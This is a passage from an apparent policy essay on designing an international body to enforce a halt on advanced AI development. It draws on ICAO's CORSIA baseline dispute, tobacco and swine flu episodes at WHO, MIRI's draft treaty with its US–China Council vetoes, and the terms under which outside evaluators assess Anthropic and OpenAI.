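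With a 12-month reserve, an agency could outlast a full 48-month American presidential term in which the United States refused to pay a 22% share. If the United States and China each paid half of a halt body's budget, the body would need a 24-month reserve to outlast a term without American payments. If both countries stopped paying, a 12-month reserve would last 12 months. The OPCW could have covered the missing quarter of its budget for four years if it had held a full year's spending in reserve.

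The largest share therefore matters as much as the size of the reserve. If no member paid more than 10% of the budget, a 12-month reserve would last ten years after any one of them stopped paying. But smaller countries would have to pay more, and many of them would have no advanced AI industry and little reason to fund inspections of other countries' data centres.

Members could also agree in advance to replace missing dues. If a member paying 22% of the budget stopped, the others would have to raise their payments by about 28% (22/78), which they might accept for a year or two. If a member paying 50% stopped, the others would have to double theirs, and some would probably refuse. WHO's planning paper, which removed the American share from the total, suggests that governments may prefer a smaller agency to a larger bill even when the increase is 28%. A reserve gives members time to negotiate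 and makes it less likely that the payer who caused the shortfall will get what it wants in the first month.

Finance ministries dislike leaving large sums unspent, and the UN's rules return unspent money to members as credits against future dues. Members who fear slack also object that a secretariat with two years' money in reserve could ignore a budget cut it deserved. The founding treaty could prevent this by letting the secretariat use the reserve only to replace unpaid dues. The staff would then have to accept a smaller budget if the members voted for one together, but until the reserve ran out, no member could impose one alone by withholding its dues.

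## Can the regulated industry be kept from writing the rules? ICAO's record

An agency with a secure income can still serve the industry it regulates, because it needs knowledge that only the industry has. ICAO depends on such knowledge more than most agencies do, because many of the people who know how aircraft behave work for the companies that build and fly them.

### From a technical panel to a national exception

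ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in 19 annexes to its founding convention. A new standard or practice typically takes about two years to develop. A panel of specialists drafts it. The Air Navigation Commission, an expert body, reviews the draft, asks governments and international associations for comments, and reviews it again before recommending it to the Council for adoption. The Commission handles 17 of the 19 annexes this way, according to *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels* by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation. The Commission grew from 19 to 21 members in 2026, according to CAPA's *ICAO to elect four additional Council member states in Nov-2026* (2026).

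Airlines and manufacturers have no vote, but they take part in the drafting. Their associations send specialists to the panels and comment on drafts, and some governments put company employees on their delegations. When the Council votes, its members usually have a single finished draft and may never see the alternatives that the specialists dropped.

IFATCA's *Making SARPs* describes how a state can depart from an adopted standard by filing a "difference". An airline or other company that failed to weaken a standard at ICAO can therefore ask its own government to file one.

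For most safety rules, the industry's involvement probably does more good than harm. A crash frightens passengers away from every airline, and companies that fly across borders want the same rules everywhere. The airlines' interests diverge from the public's when a rule costs them money and mainly benefits people who are not on board, as a climate rule does.

### The carbon scheme and its closed committee

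In 2016 ICAO's members adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). When emissions on the covered routes rise above a baseline, airlines must either buy credits from projects that reduce emissions elsewhere or claim reductions from cleaner fuel, but the scheme does not cap what they emit. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in *ICAO Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA)* that each airline multiplies its own covered emissions by a growth factor for the whole sector. If all covered flights emit 100 million tonnes and the baseline is 84 million, the factor is 16%, and an airline that emitted 10 million tonnes must offset 1.6 million. A small change in the baseline can make a large difference to how much airlines must offset. The members originally set the baseline at the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions.

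The detailed rules came from the Committee on Aviation Environmental Protection (CAEP), which advises the Council. ICAO's *State letter AN 1/17.14* (2018) traces them to a September 2017 meeting of CAEP's steering group. The Council adopted them in June 2018, and they applied from January 2019.

ICAO's rules favour open meetings, with exceptions for matters such as security and salaries. But committees choose their own working methods, and CAEP meets in private under directives that ICAO does not publish. ICSA (2019), a coalition of environmental groups, made this complaint. It was the only civil society observer on the committee, alongside seven industry organizations. Three years earlier, ICSA had told ICAO's Assembly that nobody had acknowledged its application to join a separate environmental advisory group. CAEP observers also had to sign confidentiality agreements that exposed them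 to unlimited financial liability, according to Carbon Market Watch's *EU countries under scrutiny for their role in opaque aviation agency* (2019). The public had to pay between $164 and $853 for each CAEP report.

The airlines' trade association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), wrote in a paper for ICAO's Assembly that the industry had devoted "substantial time and resources" to supporting CAEP's working groups, and that IATA had played a critical role in the scheme's development and adoption (IATA 2022).

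### How the baseline moved

In early 2020 the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop in emissions would lower the two-year average used as the baseline, so airlines would later have to offset more. IATA's *COVID-19 and CORSIA* (2020) estimated that the baseline would be about 30% stricter than planned, and asked ICAO to use 2019 alone. IATA had been lobbying for this since April, and the EU's member states backed it in June, according to AIN's *IATA, Green Lobby at Odds over New Baseline for Corsia* (2020). S&P Global (2020) reported IATA's estimate that the change could save airlines $15 billion.

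On 30 June, six weeks after IATA published its paper, the Council agreed to replace the 2020 figure with the 2019 one for the pilot phase, from 2021 to 2023. ICAO (2020) said this would spare airlines an "inappropriate economic burden", and cited a safeguard clause that members had written into the scheme for such cases. Gordon-Harper, writing for a sustainable development institute, described the decision as a response to IATA's request.

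Airlines then owed nothing for three years, because covered emissions stayed below the 2019 level. ICAO's *Technical Assessments in Support of the 2025 CORSIA Periodic Review* records only one claim for cleaner fuel in that time, by an American operator, for seven tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the original rule, airlines would probably have owed something by 2023, when international flights emitted about 530 million tonnes, roughly 88% of the 2019 total. If the covered routes had recovered at the same pace and the original baseline had been 70% of the 2019 level, as IATA predicted, airlines would have had to offset about a fifth of their covered emissions that year.

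The decision applied only to the pilot phase, so members had to settle the later baseline at the 2022 Assembly. IATA asked them to keep the baseline at 100% of 2019 emissions until 2035, while environmental groups wanted the original average back. According to GreenAir News, the Council considered four options and proposed a compromise of 85%. Carbon Pulse's *Airline lobby IATA backs off plan to weaken CORSIA emissions baseline* (2022) reported that IATA dropped its request on the second day of the Assembly. The members adopted the compromise for 2024 onwards.

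The first year with anything to offset was 2024. Abatable, a carbon-credit company, reports that covered flights emitted 363 million tonnes and that ICAO set the growth factor at about 15.9%, so airlines had to offset roughly 58 million tonnes. This implies a baseline of 305 million tonnes and covered emissions of 359 million in 2019. The table uses these figures to calculate what airlines would have had to offset under the two baselines that members rejected.

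| Baseline for 2024 | Baseline (million tonnes) | Owed by airlines (million tonnes) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100% of 2019, IATA's request in 2022 | 359 | 4 |
| 85% of 2019, adopted | 305 | 58 |
| 70% of 2019, IATA's forecast for the original rule | 251 | 112 |

IATA's request would have removed 93% of the obligation for that year. The compromise landed halfway between its request and the original rule.

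Offsetting would add little to ticket prices under either baseline. Transport & Environment, a European campaign group, calculated that offsetting a flight from Europe to the United States would add €1.70 to a ticket under the new baseline and €2.40 under the original one. CAEP put the cost of the scheme for 2024–2026 at 0.07% to 1.1% of international aviation revenue.

Airlines have until January 2028 to hand in credits for those three years. Thome (2026), in *CORSIA*, reports IATA's estimate that they will owe credits for between 169.5 and 214.8 million tonnes, while only about 43 million eligible credits are available. Yet on the scheme's tenth anniversary in October, Orient Aviation's *IATA marks the 10th anniversary of CORSIA* (2026) repeated an expectation that the scheme would have mitigated about 200 million tonnes by the end of 2026. Most of that mitigation must come from credits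 that airlines have not yet bought.

### Capture, or experts in an emergency?

InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate lobbying, considers this a strong case of capture. Its *Corporate Capture and the UN International Civil Aviation Organization* (2025) argues that IATA proposed the scheme, helped develop it and then successfully campaigned to weaken it. Industry delegates outnumbered environmental ones by 14 to one at CAEP's meeting in February 2025. Its earlier study, *Climate Negotiations at UN's Aviation Agency at Risk of 'Capture' by Industry*, put the ratio at more than seven to one for meetings since the 2015 Paris climate agreement.

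Reserving decisions for states gives little protection against an industry whose employees can represent those states. ICAO says in its defence that only countries take decisions and that observers merely supply expertise. But in Eco-Business' *UN aviation body pushes back on transparency, influence concerns on sustainability talks*, ICAO's spokesperson also said that nobody tells the organization whether a country's representatives work for companies. InfluenceMap had found more than 20 who worked for aviation or fossil fuel firms.

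The defence has better arguments. Climate Home News' *Aviation's black box* acknowledges that some of CAEP's work involves sensitive commercial data. A manufacturer would not share test results for a new engine if its rivals could read them. IATA's case for the 2019 baseline was also reasonable on its own terms. IATA argued that members had created the scheme to hold net emissions steady, and that if emissions stayed below the 2019 level because aircraft were not flying, there was no growth to offset. It also warned that a much stricter baseline might drive countries out of the scheme, which was still voluntary. European governments, which generally wanted stronger climate rules than IATA did, accepted the change.

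An independent analysis published before the decision undermines part of this. In *Should CORSIA be changed due to the COVID-19 crisis?*, Schneider and Graichen (2020) pointed out that the pandemic would lower future traffic as well as the baseline, and that the two effects would partly cancel out. With a fast recovery, the existing rules would have required slightly more offsetting than airlines had expected before the pandemic, and with a slow one, none in the pilot phase and slightly less than expected afterwards. Permanently switching to a 2019 baseline would have cut total offsetting by about 25% to 75%. Schneider and Graichen recommended waiting for the 2022 review, and noted that the scheme already let governments reduce airlines' obligations in the pilot phase. IATA had dismissed that option as marginal relief.

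The Council therefore had a milder remedy available but chose the one the airlines wanted. This shows that the industry had influence, but governments also had their own reasons to agree, since many were spending public money to keep their airlines in business. The 2022 result is hard to reconcile with full capture, because IATA asked for a baseline that would have required almost no offsetting in 2024 and didn't get it. ICAO's staff don't appear to have disobeyed anyone in either year. Whatever influence the airlines had came mainly through the experts who prepared the options and the governments that voted.

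Airlines also gained from having a scheme at all. In its 2022 paper, IATA asked the Assembly to rule out national or regional charges on emissions that CORSIA already covers. In 2026 it is using the scheme to argue against an EU proposal to extend Europe's own carbon market to destinations within 5,000 kilometres. Stigler's theory of capture would predict this, since a mild global rule can benefit an industry more than no rule if it keeps out stricter ones. AI companies might support a lenient international limit for the same reason.

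### What states did to ICAO, and what ICAO did to one

ICAO's other well-known failures had more to do with governments and managers than with airlines. Taiwan controls a busy stretch of Asian airspace, but China regards it as a province and opposes its participation in ICAO. ICAO let Taiwanese officials attend its 2013 Assembly as guests but did not invite them in 2016, after relations between Taipei and Beijing had worsened. The decision looked like capture because the Secretary General at the time, Fang Liu, was Chinese, but most members recognize Beijing, so the exclusion may also have reflected what they wanted. ICAO's conduct on Twitter in January 2020 is harder to defend. During the first weeks of Covid-19, it blocked researchers and others who criticized Taiwan's exclusion, saying it was protecting the integrity of its information.

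In November 2016 hackers broke into ICAO's computers and used them to threaten its members' systems. The Canadian broadcaster CBC obtained internal documents and reported in 2019 that the likely culprits had links to China, that ICAO's technology staff had obstructed the response, and that Liu had declined to investigate the officials involved. ICAO replied that the reports exaggerated the damage. An employee who pursued the matter complained of retaliation, and in October 2019 the United States held back dues while it demanded better protection for whistleblowers. The United States, a large contributor, was using its budget leverage against what looked like real misconduct, and insulating the staff more thoroughly from that pressure would have protected the accused officials.

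ICAO's treatment of Russia was firmer. A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014 and killed all 298 people on board. In 2022 Australia and the Netherlands took a case against Russia to the ICAO Council, which has the power to settle disputes between members. In May 2025 the Council found that Russia had broken its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight, the first time it had decided such a dispute on the merits. Russia could not vote on the case, because it had lost its Council seat in the 2022 election and the convention bars members from voting on their own disputes. The ruling still came almost eleven years after the attack, and Russia rejected it and appealed to the International Court of Justice. The Council was able to rule against a major power, but it could draw on a long criminal investigation by other governments, and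 airlines had strong reasons to want the rule upheld.

### Tobacco companies inside WHO

WHO has faced an industry that wanted to stop its work altogether. In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. Some suggested that the companies had worked secretly against WHO. In response, Brundtland, then WHO's Director-General, appointed a committee of outside experts in 1999 to investigate. Thomas Zeltner, a senior Swiss health official, chaired it.

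The committee reported in 2000 that the companies had seen WHO as one of their main enemies. They had tried to turn other UN agencies against its tobacco work, paid supposedly independent experts to criticize it, and set up events to draw journalists away from its conferences. Some consultants had advised WHO without disclosing their ties to the industry. The committee called the effort "elaborate, well financed, sophisticated, and usually invisible". It believed the companies had slowed WHO's work, but could not measure by how much.

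One target was a study of second-hand smoke by WHO's cancer research agency. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz, who examined the companies' documents for *The Lancet* in 2000, estimated that the study cost $1.5 million to $3 million over ten years. Philip Morris had budgeted $2 million for its response in a single year.

Governments responded with a rule in the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, that requires parties to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with them. WHO itself has had a formal policy of not engaging with the tobacco industry since 2016.

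The companies then sought influence by other routes. In 2017 Reuters published internal Philip Morris documents describing a campaign to influence the treaty's conferences through national delegations, partly by encouraging governments to send fewer health officials and more from finance or trade ministries. The parties have sometimes excluded the public from conference sessions because they could not otherwise keep lobbyists out. ICAO's critics, by contrast, want its meetings opened to the public to expose the industry's influence.

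### Secret advisers in the swine flu pandemic

WHO was slower to protect itself from industries it works with. Its declaration of a swine flu pandemic in June 2009 triggered contracts under which governments bought large quantities of vaccine. WHO kept the names of its emergency committee members secret to protect them from outside pressure. The pandemic proved milder than many had feared, and people began to ask who had advised WHO.

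In June 2010 the *British Medical Journal* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs had received money from the drugs' makers. WHO had not published these ties with the guidance. That same month, a report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused WHO of serious failures of transparency. In August WHO released the names of the committee's members, several of whom had declared links to industry.

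A 2011 independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American health policy expert, was more favourable. It found no evidence of malfeasance and no direct evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions, but it criticized WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and handling conflicts of interest poorly. The advisers may well have given honest advice, since a new flu virus was spreading quickly and nobody yet knew how dangerous it was. But because of the secrecy, WHO could not show this when it mattered. WHO now publishes the names of its emergency committees' members.

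### Which barriers changed conduct?

Disclosure has the best record of revealing influence. The public learned the extent of the tobacco campaign only because American courts forced the release of documents. It is much less certain that disclosure makes advisers behave better. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who were paid more when the estimate was high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough. Admitting a conflict may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. Strangers estimating the value of coins are in a very different position from scientists with reputations to protect,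 but the result is a reason not to rely on declarations alone.

Open meetings have been tested less, because ICAO has opened up only a little. It has put CAEP's technical analyses of CORSIA online since June 2021, according to ICAO's *The 2022 CORSIA periodic review* (2022). The industry did worse in 2022 than in 2020, but air traffic was also recovering by then, which made relief harder to justify, so publication may have had no effect. InfluenceMap (2025) found that the report of CAEP's February 2025 meeting took seven months to appear. It came out 11 days before the Assembly and listed attendees without naming their companies. ICAO responded to InfluenceMap's charge of capture by promising more transparency and a "cultural transformation", according to FLYING's *U.N. Aviation Agency 'Captured' by Industry, Report Argues*.

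Cooling-off periods, which make officials wait before they take jobs in the industry, are the hardest to judge from these cases. The tobacco guidelines ask only that officials give notice if they plan to join a tobacco company within a set time after leaving. Research on American agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, which supports a waiting period. A study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that those who left for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because this showed their skill to future employers. A long waiting period might also discourage the best specialists from becoming officials.

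Excluding the industry had the clearest effect on its conduct. Tobacco companies lost their open role in making health policy and had to work through governments and intermediaries, at greater risk of scandal. WHO could exclude them because it did not need their help to establish that smoking kills, whereas ICAO could not write a standard for a new engine without the people who designed it. A halt body would resemble WHO in trying to stop companies from doing something very profitable, but much of what it needed to know would be inside those companies, as with ICAO, so it could not shut their engineers out completely. It could question them on the record and keep them out of the meetings where its staff drafted the rules, but it would also have to know which government delegates were being paid by a company.

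## What proposed bodies for an AI halt provide

Several groups have published designs for an international body that would limit or stop AI development, and most borrow from the IAEA or ICAO. The most complete is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present its fifteen articles with a commentary on each. They define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and want governments to ban it until someone knows how to build it safely. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign.

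### Two members, two vetoes

The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need permission and monitoring, while smaller ones need neither. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so it would be impractical to break the ban with a small hidden cluster.

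In the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a technical body tracks the chips, checks what they are computing and keeps a list of permitted training methods. An Executive Council above it, whose first members are the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General, who heads the technical body. The Council bears only a slight resemblance to its stated model, the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Board has 35 members and can find a breach by majority vote, whereas both Council members must agree to every proactive decision, and either can veto a decision of the technical body.

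| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Challenge inspection of a suspected site | Both Council members |
| Finding that a country broke the agreement | Both Council members |
| Budget, and each member's share of it | Both Council members |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Both Council members |
| Amending the agreement | Both Council members |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors on site |
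| Emergency change to a threshold, for 30 days | The Director-General |
| Vetoing a decision of the technical body | Either Council member |
| Sabotage or a military strike on a dangerous project | Any party with credible evidence |

The emergency power gives the staff most of their freedom. Suppose researchers found a way to train models with a seventh of the computation, roughly the gain one study credits to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Director-General could immediately lower the upper limit from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³. After thirty days the change would lapse unless both Council members approved it, so either could end it by doing nothing. A member might also try to veto it on the first day, because Article III does not clearly exempt emergency changes from the general veto, and an essay by the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes them as effective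 for 30 days unless the Council objects.

A member that refuses every permanent reduction would slowly undo the halt. The computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a run at the lower threshold, which needs no permission, could match what takes 10²⁴ operations today. The draft also bans the research behind this trend, which should slow it, but Scher and colleagues expect some progress to continue.

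### If a Council member comes under suspicion

If American intelligence found signs of a secret training run in China, the United States could raise a formal concern, which China would have to acknowledge within 36 hours and answer within five days. If the answer was unconvincing, the United States could request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. Once the Council called for one, China would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. Until they entered, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it.

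But under Article X the Council can call for an inspection only by consensus, so China can block it. Even if China agrees to be inspected, it can still reject particular inspectors, because the inspected country and the country that made the request must both approve the team. The draft has no rule against a member voting on its own case. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, since under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote against it. Members can also veto inspections outside their own territory, so the United States could block one in an allied country and China could do the same for a partner.

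China could not hide everything this way. Verification at declared data centres would be continuous and would not need a new vote. The technical body would have to pass all its information, unfiltered, to both governments, and each would also run its own verification. If China pressed the staff to overlook something at a declared site, the United States would have the same data. This would protect strongly against capture by one member, but it relies much more on rivalry between the members than on the independence of the staff. Article III omits the IAEA's rule against staff taking instructions from governments. The main gap is undeclared sites, which inspectors could enter only with the suspected member's consent.

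A deadlocked Council could not find a breach either, since that too needs consensus. The United States could then invoke Article XII, which lets any party with credible evidence take "protective actions" ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes. These are a last resort, normally taken after sanctions and other milder steps. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but a Council member could block criticism of its own attack. The United States would have to choose between accepting China's refusal and acting on its own intelligence, which was wrong about Iraq in 2003. The refusal would be some evidence of a breach, though a government protecting a military secret might refuse an inspection while complying with the halt.

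Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 strikes on Iran among the precedents for Article XII. They also count it as an advantage that chips gathered in declared facilities would be easier to destroy, since the risk of losing them should deter cheating. But the same risk gives a government that fears attack a reason to leave some of its chips unregistered.

### If a Council member stops paying

The Council's two members alone fund the regular budget, on a scale they set. If they split the cost equally and one stopped paying, the technical body would lose half its income and could continue at full strength only until its reserve ran out. The draft has no penalty for arrears, so the member in debt would keep its seat and vetoes.

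Both members have to approve the budget, so either could limit funding without falling into debt, by holding out for a small budget and then paying its share on time. Article III does not carry the previous year's budget forward if they fail to agree.

Article VII contains something close to a sanction for underfunding, apparently by accident. If the technical body judges that it can no longer verify what a set of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. On paper, a member that withheld money from the inspectors might therefore have to shut down its own data centres along with everyone else's. A government whose economy depended on those chips would have good reason to pay. But either member could veto the technical body's judgment, and continuing to check that the chips stayed off would also cost money.

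Underfunding the technical body would hurt the two members least, because their intelligence agencies would still let each watch the other. Smaller countries would lose their main source of information about both.

### If a Council member wants the head removed

The Director-General serves a four-year term and can serve a second. The Council can recall the Director-General early, but the draft sets no separate voting rule for this, so the consensus rule presumably applies and neither member could dismiss the Director-General alone. José Bustani had less protection at the OPCW, where the United States could remove him by winning a vote.

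A second term also needs the agreement of both members, which makes the head much easier to threaten. The United States needed 12 of 35 votes to stop Mohamed ElBaradei's third term at the IAEA and could not get them, while on MIRI's Council one vote would be enough. A Director-General who wanted a second term would have to avoid badly offending either government during the first. A member could also reject every candidate and leave the post empty, as the United States did with seats on the WTO's Appellate Body.

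Article XIII gives the Director-General one power that is hard to reverse, which is to release detailed information to the public if this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A member that heard of a planned release could try to veto it, but a veto would be too late once people had read the report, and the member would need the other member's help to dismiss the Director-General. A Director-General in a second term, with no reappointment to lose, could use this power much as WHO's staff used travel warnings in 2003.

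### The position of everyone else

Scher and colleagues justify the design on the grounds that power over the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". No halt could work without the United States and China, and the fewer governments that have to agree, the faster the rules can change. Mearsheimer would accept the first part of that argument. Scher and colleagues leave it to negotiation whether other countries join the Council.

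The Council MIRI proposes could amend the entire agreement as soon as its members agreed. This speed is an advantage over ICAO, which needed nearly ten years to add four seats to its Council. The other parties to the agreement could make recommendations but would have no vote on amendments.

Other countries would therefore have little defence against the United States and China acting together. The draft makes it difficult for either power to capture the technical body alone but easy for them to capture it jointly. The body may permit training above the upper limit for purposes that the Director-General considers safe, as long as neither country objects, so the two could agree to exempt one large project each, and no other country could stop them. Meanwhile, a laboratory in France or India would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector to train a medium-sized model.

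Under MIRI's withdrawal clause, a departing country must give a year's notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment, and accept that others may still attack any dangerous project it starts. In Stone's account, weaker members tolerate a leading state partly because they can leave if it interferes too often. MIRI's clause would largely remove that option. It would do less to keep the United States or China in, since nobody could easily force either to give up its chips.

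The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have spent years successfully solving alignment problems, which concern making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The version they presented at a 2026 conference also cites a public statement, with tens of thousands of signatures, that asks for broad scientific consensus and strong public support first. Under the draft, the Council would have to judge whether scientists agreed, and either of its members could keep the halt in place.

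### Agencies on the IAEA and ICAO patterns

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested an agency like the IAEA for the most powerful AI systems, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for the idea. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a draft worldwide moratorium, with some principles taken from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. An agency that copied the IAEA's voting and funding rules would collect dues from all its members, and its board could find a breach by majority vote, so neither the United States nor China could block a finding alone.

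An AI agency copied closely from the IAEA would also inherit its worst gap, which is that the nuclear powers choose which sites to open under the NPT. If the United States and China had the same choice, the agency would miss much of the world's advanced computing. MIRI's draft is stronger here because it opens declared data centres in both countries to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention is also a better precedent because it applies the same rules to every member.

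*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization modeled partly on ICAO. It would certify countries whose regulators met an international standard, rather than license companies itself. Certified countries could refuse to buy AI products from uncertified ones or to sell them chips. National regulators would see most of the trade secrets, so companies would have less to fear from foreign inspectors. Many governments would impose the penalties separately, so no council would have to order them. If the organization also copied ICAO's voting rules, no single government could protect itself with a veto.

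The scheme would be difficult to enforce against the United States. If the American regulator went easy on an American company, the organization would have to withdraw the country's certificate. Other governments would then have to stop buying American AI products and risk losing American chips in return. They might do that to a small state, but it is hard to imagine them doing it to the United States. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to a military training run. Companies could influence the standards by supplying the experts who draft them, as the airlines did at ICAO.

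*A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on superintelligence. It divides the international work among a commission that would oversee the limits, a tribunal that would hear disputes, and a joint laboratory that would do research. The tribunal addresses a problem that MIRI's draft leaves open, which is that a suspected country with a veto on a council can block a finding against itself. Because that country could not veto a tribunal's judgment, it would have to interfere earlier, when governments choose the judges.

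The joint laboratory would give governments knowledge that only companies would otherwise have, so the commission would depend less on the industry for advice. But its scientists might press for larger training runs than anyone else was allowed, and the governments enforcing the limits would also own the laboratory seeking exceptions. A frontier laboratory would also cost far more than an inspectorate, which would make its largest funders harder to refuse.

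### Outsiders inside AI companies

Inspectors of this kind do not exist yet, but in the autumn of 2026 two leading AI companies began to admit outside evaluators under written terms, which show how much access a company will offer voluntarily.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, would get employee-like access. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

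OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR, in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), judged the pilot much stricter than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but also thought the company had fallen short of the promise.

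Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms on which an outside group assesses an AI company. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides whether they may see anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

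A halt body could not work under that last condition. A company that broke a training limit would probably not release the model, at least at first, so the evidence would concern the kind of system that Transluce cannot write about. The approval of individual evaluators resembles Article X of MIRI's draft, which lets the inspected country reject inspectors. Both powers have a legitimate purpose, since an evaluator or inspector might be a spy or have ties to a competitor, but they also let the inspected party reject the candidates most likely to cause it trouble.

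Apollo Research's staff can question OpenAI's employees, but under terms Mowshowitz quotes, they cannot publish what they learn that way unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. So they could not publish a whistleblower's remark by itself. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, adds that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That delay is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but after a breach of a halt it would give the company time to remove evidence, as Iran did at its undeclared sites.

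The most useful part of these agreements is the evaluators' right to report what was redacted or refused. OpenAI cannot demand redactions from Apollo merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redaction affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Inspectors for a halt body could do the same. If a government made them withhold a measurement, they could at least tell other members that it had done so and how much less certain their conclusions were as a result.

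Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is above the company's managers, but it still belongs to the organization under examination. Under MIRI's draft, the information similarly goes first to the Council, which may include the party under suspicion.

A company can withdraw access from evaluators it has invited. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before Anthropic announced its terms, argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. It also pointed to METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about revocable authority would not apply to a halt body with a treaty right of entry, but the one about social ties would, because the body's inspectors would come from the same small profession.

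Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation has no established system of funding and no standard for what evaluators should see or report. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine, but a firm that makes money by helping clients deploy AI can meet that condition and still prefer reassuring results.

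### How AI differs from reactors, epidemics and aircraft

The AI industry depends on few firms, whereas aviation regulators can consult hundreds of airlines and nuclear engineers work in dozens of countries. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need.

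This concentration makes a register of chips feasible, because inspectors can start counting at a handful of factories. The concentration also lets several governments obstruct the work. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have no seat on MIRI's first Council, although the halt would need all three. Taiwan is the hardest case, as its exclusion from ICAO's Assembly showed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a party to the NPT.

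Expertise is just as scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building the most advanced models. A halt would put many of these people out of work, so the halt body could hire some of them. The halt would also make industry jobs less attractive, since no company could lawfully offer work on larger models. But many of the people hired would own shares that might rise in value if the halt ended, and others might come to depend on the halt for their salaries.

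Publishing findings is a larger problem for a body overseeing an AI halt than in the other three fields. WHO protects people by publishing warnings, and airlines learn from published accident reports. The IAEA can report how much uranium is missing without helping anyone build a bomb. If inspectors of an AI halt discovered a way to train a forbidden model with a tenth of the usual computation, publishing their evidence could teach others the method. Even if the body lowered the computation threshold without explaining why, every laboratory would learn that such a method existed.

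Anthropic gives two reasons for keeping information from the public: malicious actors could use some of it, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A halt body would need the second kind to prove that a company had exceeded a training limit. Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments could both examine the evidence, but India or Brazil would usually have to take their word for it. A joint statement by the two rivals would be quite convincing if it accused a third country, but less so if it cleared both of them, since they might have agreed to overlook each other's projects.

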